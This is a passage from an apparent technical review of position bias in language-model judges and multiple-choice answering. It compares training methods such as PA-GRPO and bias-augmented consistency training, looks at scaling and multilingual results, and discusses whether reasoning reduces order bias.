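The PreferenceBench results are the clearest sign that the judge had partly learned the training format. Consistency fell by more than 20 points on both separate tests, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to about 75%. This may be because the judge had learned to use "A" as another name for the first response, which was always labelled A in training. If B comes first, a judge that prefers the first response but calls it "A" ends up choosing the response it likes less.

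This explanation fits the accuracy figures. If each separate test pairs the familiar layout with one where B comes first, and the judge is right 86% of the time in the familiar layout, it must be right only about 63% of the time in the unfamiliar one to average 75%. Zheng and colleagues didn't run the separate tests on the untrained Llama, so it isn't clear whether the training caused this weakness or failed to remove it. Shuffling letters and positions independently during training might help.

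Accuracy fell on the multiple-choice tests as well. On ARC-Challenge, it was 89.3% when both changed together but about 81% on each separate test. Consistency hardly changed, because the model was wrong more often in the unfamiliar layouts but kept choosing the same wrong options. On GPQA, accuracy in the label-only test was 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Rewording the prompt mattered much less. Zheng and colleagues used a new prompt that listed criteria for a good answer and told the judge not to let the order or labels influence it. RStd changed by no more than 0.01 on any of the seven benchmarks. This instruction might have hidden some bias that would appear with another wording. The new prompt also kept A before B and the same answer format, so it was a milder change than those in the separate tests.

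### Effects on other abilities

Zheng and colleagues tested PA-GRPO only on tasks with a fixed set of choices, and they note that agreement is harder to define for long written answers. Guda and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. Neither study measured calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The best evidence on broader effects comes from methods covered earlier. Brown and McIlroy-Young's fine-tuning barely changed their model's ability to predict ordinary text, and Pos2Distill, from Wang and colleagues, also helped with document tasks other than the one used for training.

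Chat models can also be biased by other parts of a prompt, such as an answer the user suggests. If resistance to irrelevant features were one general skill, training a model to ignore such suggestions might also reduce its position bias. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*.

The method first has the model answer an ordinary question, usually with step-by-step reasoning. It then adds a sentence in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option, and fine-tunes the model to give its original answer to this new prompt, so no answer key is needed. The training data contained 10,000 such examples, half with reasoning and half without, plus 10,000 instruction-following examples. A control model was trained on its own answers to prompts without the suggestion.

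The table gives some of their results. In the rows with a suggested answer, a mislabelled example or a wrong argument, the percentage is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. In the other two rows, it is how often the model changed its answer.

| Feature of the prompt | Before training | Control | Trained to ignore suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
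| User suggests a wrong answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An example has the wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes a wrong argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two responses swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |

The training reduced seven untargeted biases more than the control did, but it had almost no effect on position bias. In the position bias test, GPT-3.5 compared a response from GPT-3.5 with one from GPT-4. It changed its verdict about as often as random guessing would, both before and after training.

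Chua and colleagues suggest that position bias is harder to remove this way because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Their method also can't target position bias directly, since it needs a prompt without the bias and a list of options always has some order. Averaging the model's answers over different option orders can avoid this problem by providing an unbiased target.

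The training didn't make answers more consistent across paraphrases either. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree and one bit when they split evenly between two options. GPT-3.5's entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, in both the trained model and the control. GPT-4's was 0.76 bits, so GPT-3.5 had room to improve. Consistency therefore doesn't seem to be a single skill that a model can learn from one kind of example.

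Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control fell about as much, to 61.1%. The MT-Bench score for following instructions rose from 8.35 to 8.41 out of 10, but it fell to 8.25 when Chua and colleagues left out the instruction examples. Mixing in such ordinary data therefore probably helps preserve other abilities.

Accuracy fell most, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly. The model seems to have learned to disregard some text that it should have followed. Training a model to ignore order could cause a similar problem on tasks where order matters, such as following a list of steps, so developers should test those tasks too.

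### Do larger models still need the training?

Researchers tested most of the training methods on models small enough to retrain cheaply. If larger models already ignore order, there is less reason to train them. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* compares eight models, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, using the answer-moving test on MMLU. For seven of them, the table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter in percentage points. The last column gives the average gap across Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with reasoning.

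| Model | English, direct answer | English, five examples | English, reasoning | Other languages, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

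The study concludes that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model clearly has the most, but the trend among the others is weak. With direct answers, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and even DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. The 56.9-point gap appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples, which can themselves add bias.

A model can also have a small gap and still give different answers in different orders, since changes that favour different letters can cancel out.

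Bias was often stronger outside English. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had one of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese. The study used 1,425 questions for each of the other languages, so chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not gaps this large.

Training models to ignore answer order is promising for other languages, but there is little evidence that it works there. Zheng and colleagues tested only in English. Khan and L's very small tests in Arabic and Bengali showed no benefit from shuffling. A developer would probably need to include the target language in both the training data and the tests.

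The same study found smaller gaps when one of 20 documents contained the answer. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2 to 4 points for the other models. But the other 19 documents were chosen at random, so they were probably less misleading than real search results. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that models become more sensitive to a task's position as the prompt gets longer, and that standard reasoning tests don't detect this because they rarely control the position.

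When models write questions instead of answering them, larger models don't seem to spread the correct answers more evenly across positions. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B spread them much less evenly than Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did. Reasoning versions of models spread them somewhat more evenly, but the results were still far from balanced.

### When reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering reduced the accuracy gap between answer letters on English MMLU questions in six of the eight models. With their longer "thinking" modes on, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were almost equally accurate at every letter, and the study calls such models nearly immune to position bias. But it tested thinking modes only on these two, and V4 already had little bias without thinking on. V4 was also slightly less accurate with thinking on, perhaps because it reasoned too much about simple questions.

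In document tasks, thinking seems to help by making the model compare sources. The study examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of cases and missed the most relevant document in another 28%. The rest had no clear explanation.

Other results are less favourable. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models were still susceptible to position bias when they acted as judges. In economic choices, reasoning can even make the bias stronger. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates position bias in four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, where zero means no preference for either place:

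| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

With written reasoning, the bias grew in all four models and also changed direction in Qwen3-8B. The paper suggests the reasoning may justify an answer the model already favours because of its position. The models' choices also generally became less random, which may account for part of the increase.

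In Zheng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, reasoning made the untrained Llama-3.1-8B more consistent on all seven benchmarks. The type of task may explain the difference. A model can reason its way to the right answer to an exam question whatever the order of the options, but a choice that depends on one's attitude to risk has no right answer, so the model can make a good argument for either option. Reasoning is therefore a less dependable remedy for order bias in judgements of taste or preference, and a developer should measure its effect on the actual task.

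Training can help more than reasoning, even where reasoning helps. Llama trained with PA-GRPO and answering directly was more accurate and more consistent on all seven benchmarks than untrained Llama with reasoning. Qwen3-8B trained with PA-GRPO was also more consistent than the larger, untrained Qwen3-32B on all seven benchmarks and more accurate on five. Qwen3-32B probably answered without reasoning, as the untrained Llama did in the same comparison, so part of Qwen3-8B's advantage may come from reasoning.

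Training is therefore most likely to be worth its cost for small models that give many short answers, since they would otherwise have to write out their reasoning every time. Guda and colleagues estimate that training their adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model costs $6 to $9 per run, but the adapter transfers poorly, so a developer might need a separate run for each kind of question. A large model that already reasons at length about questions with clear answers probably has little left to gain.
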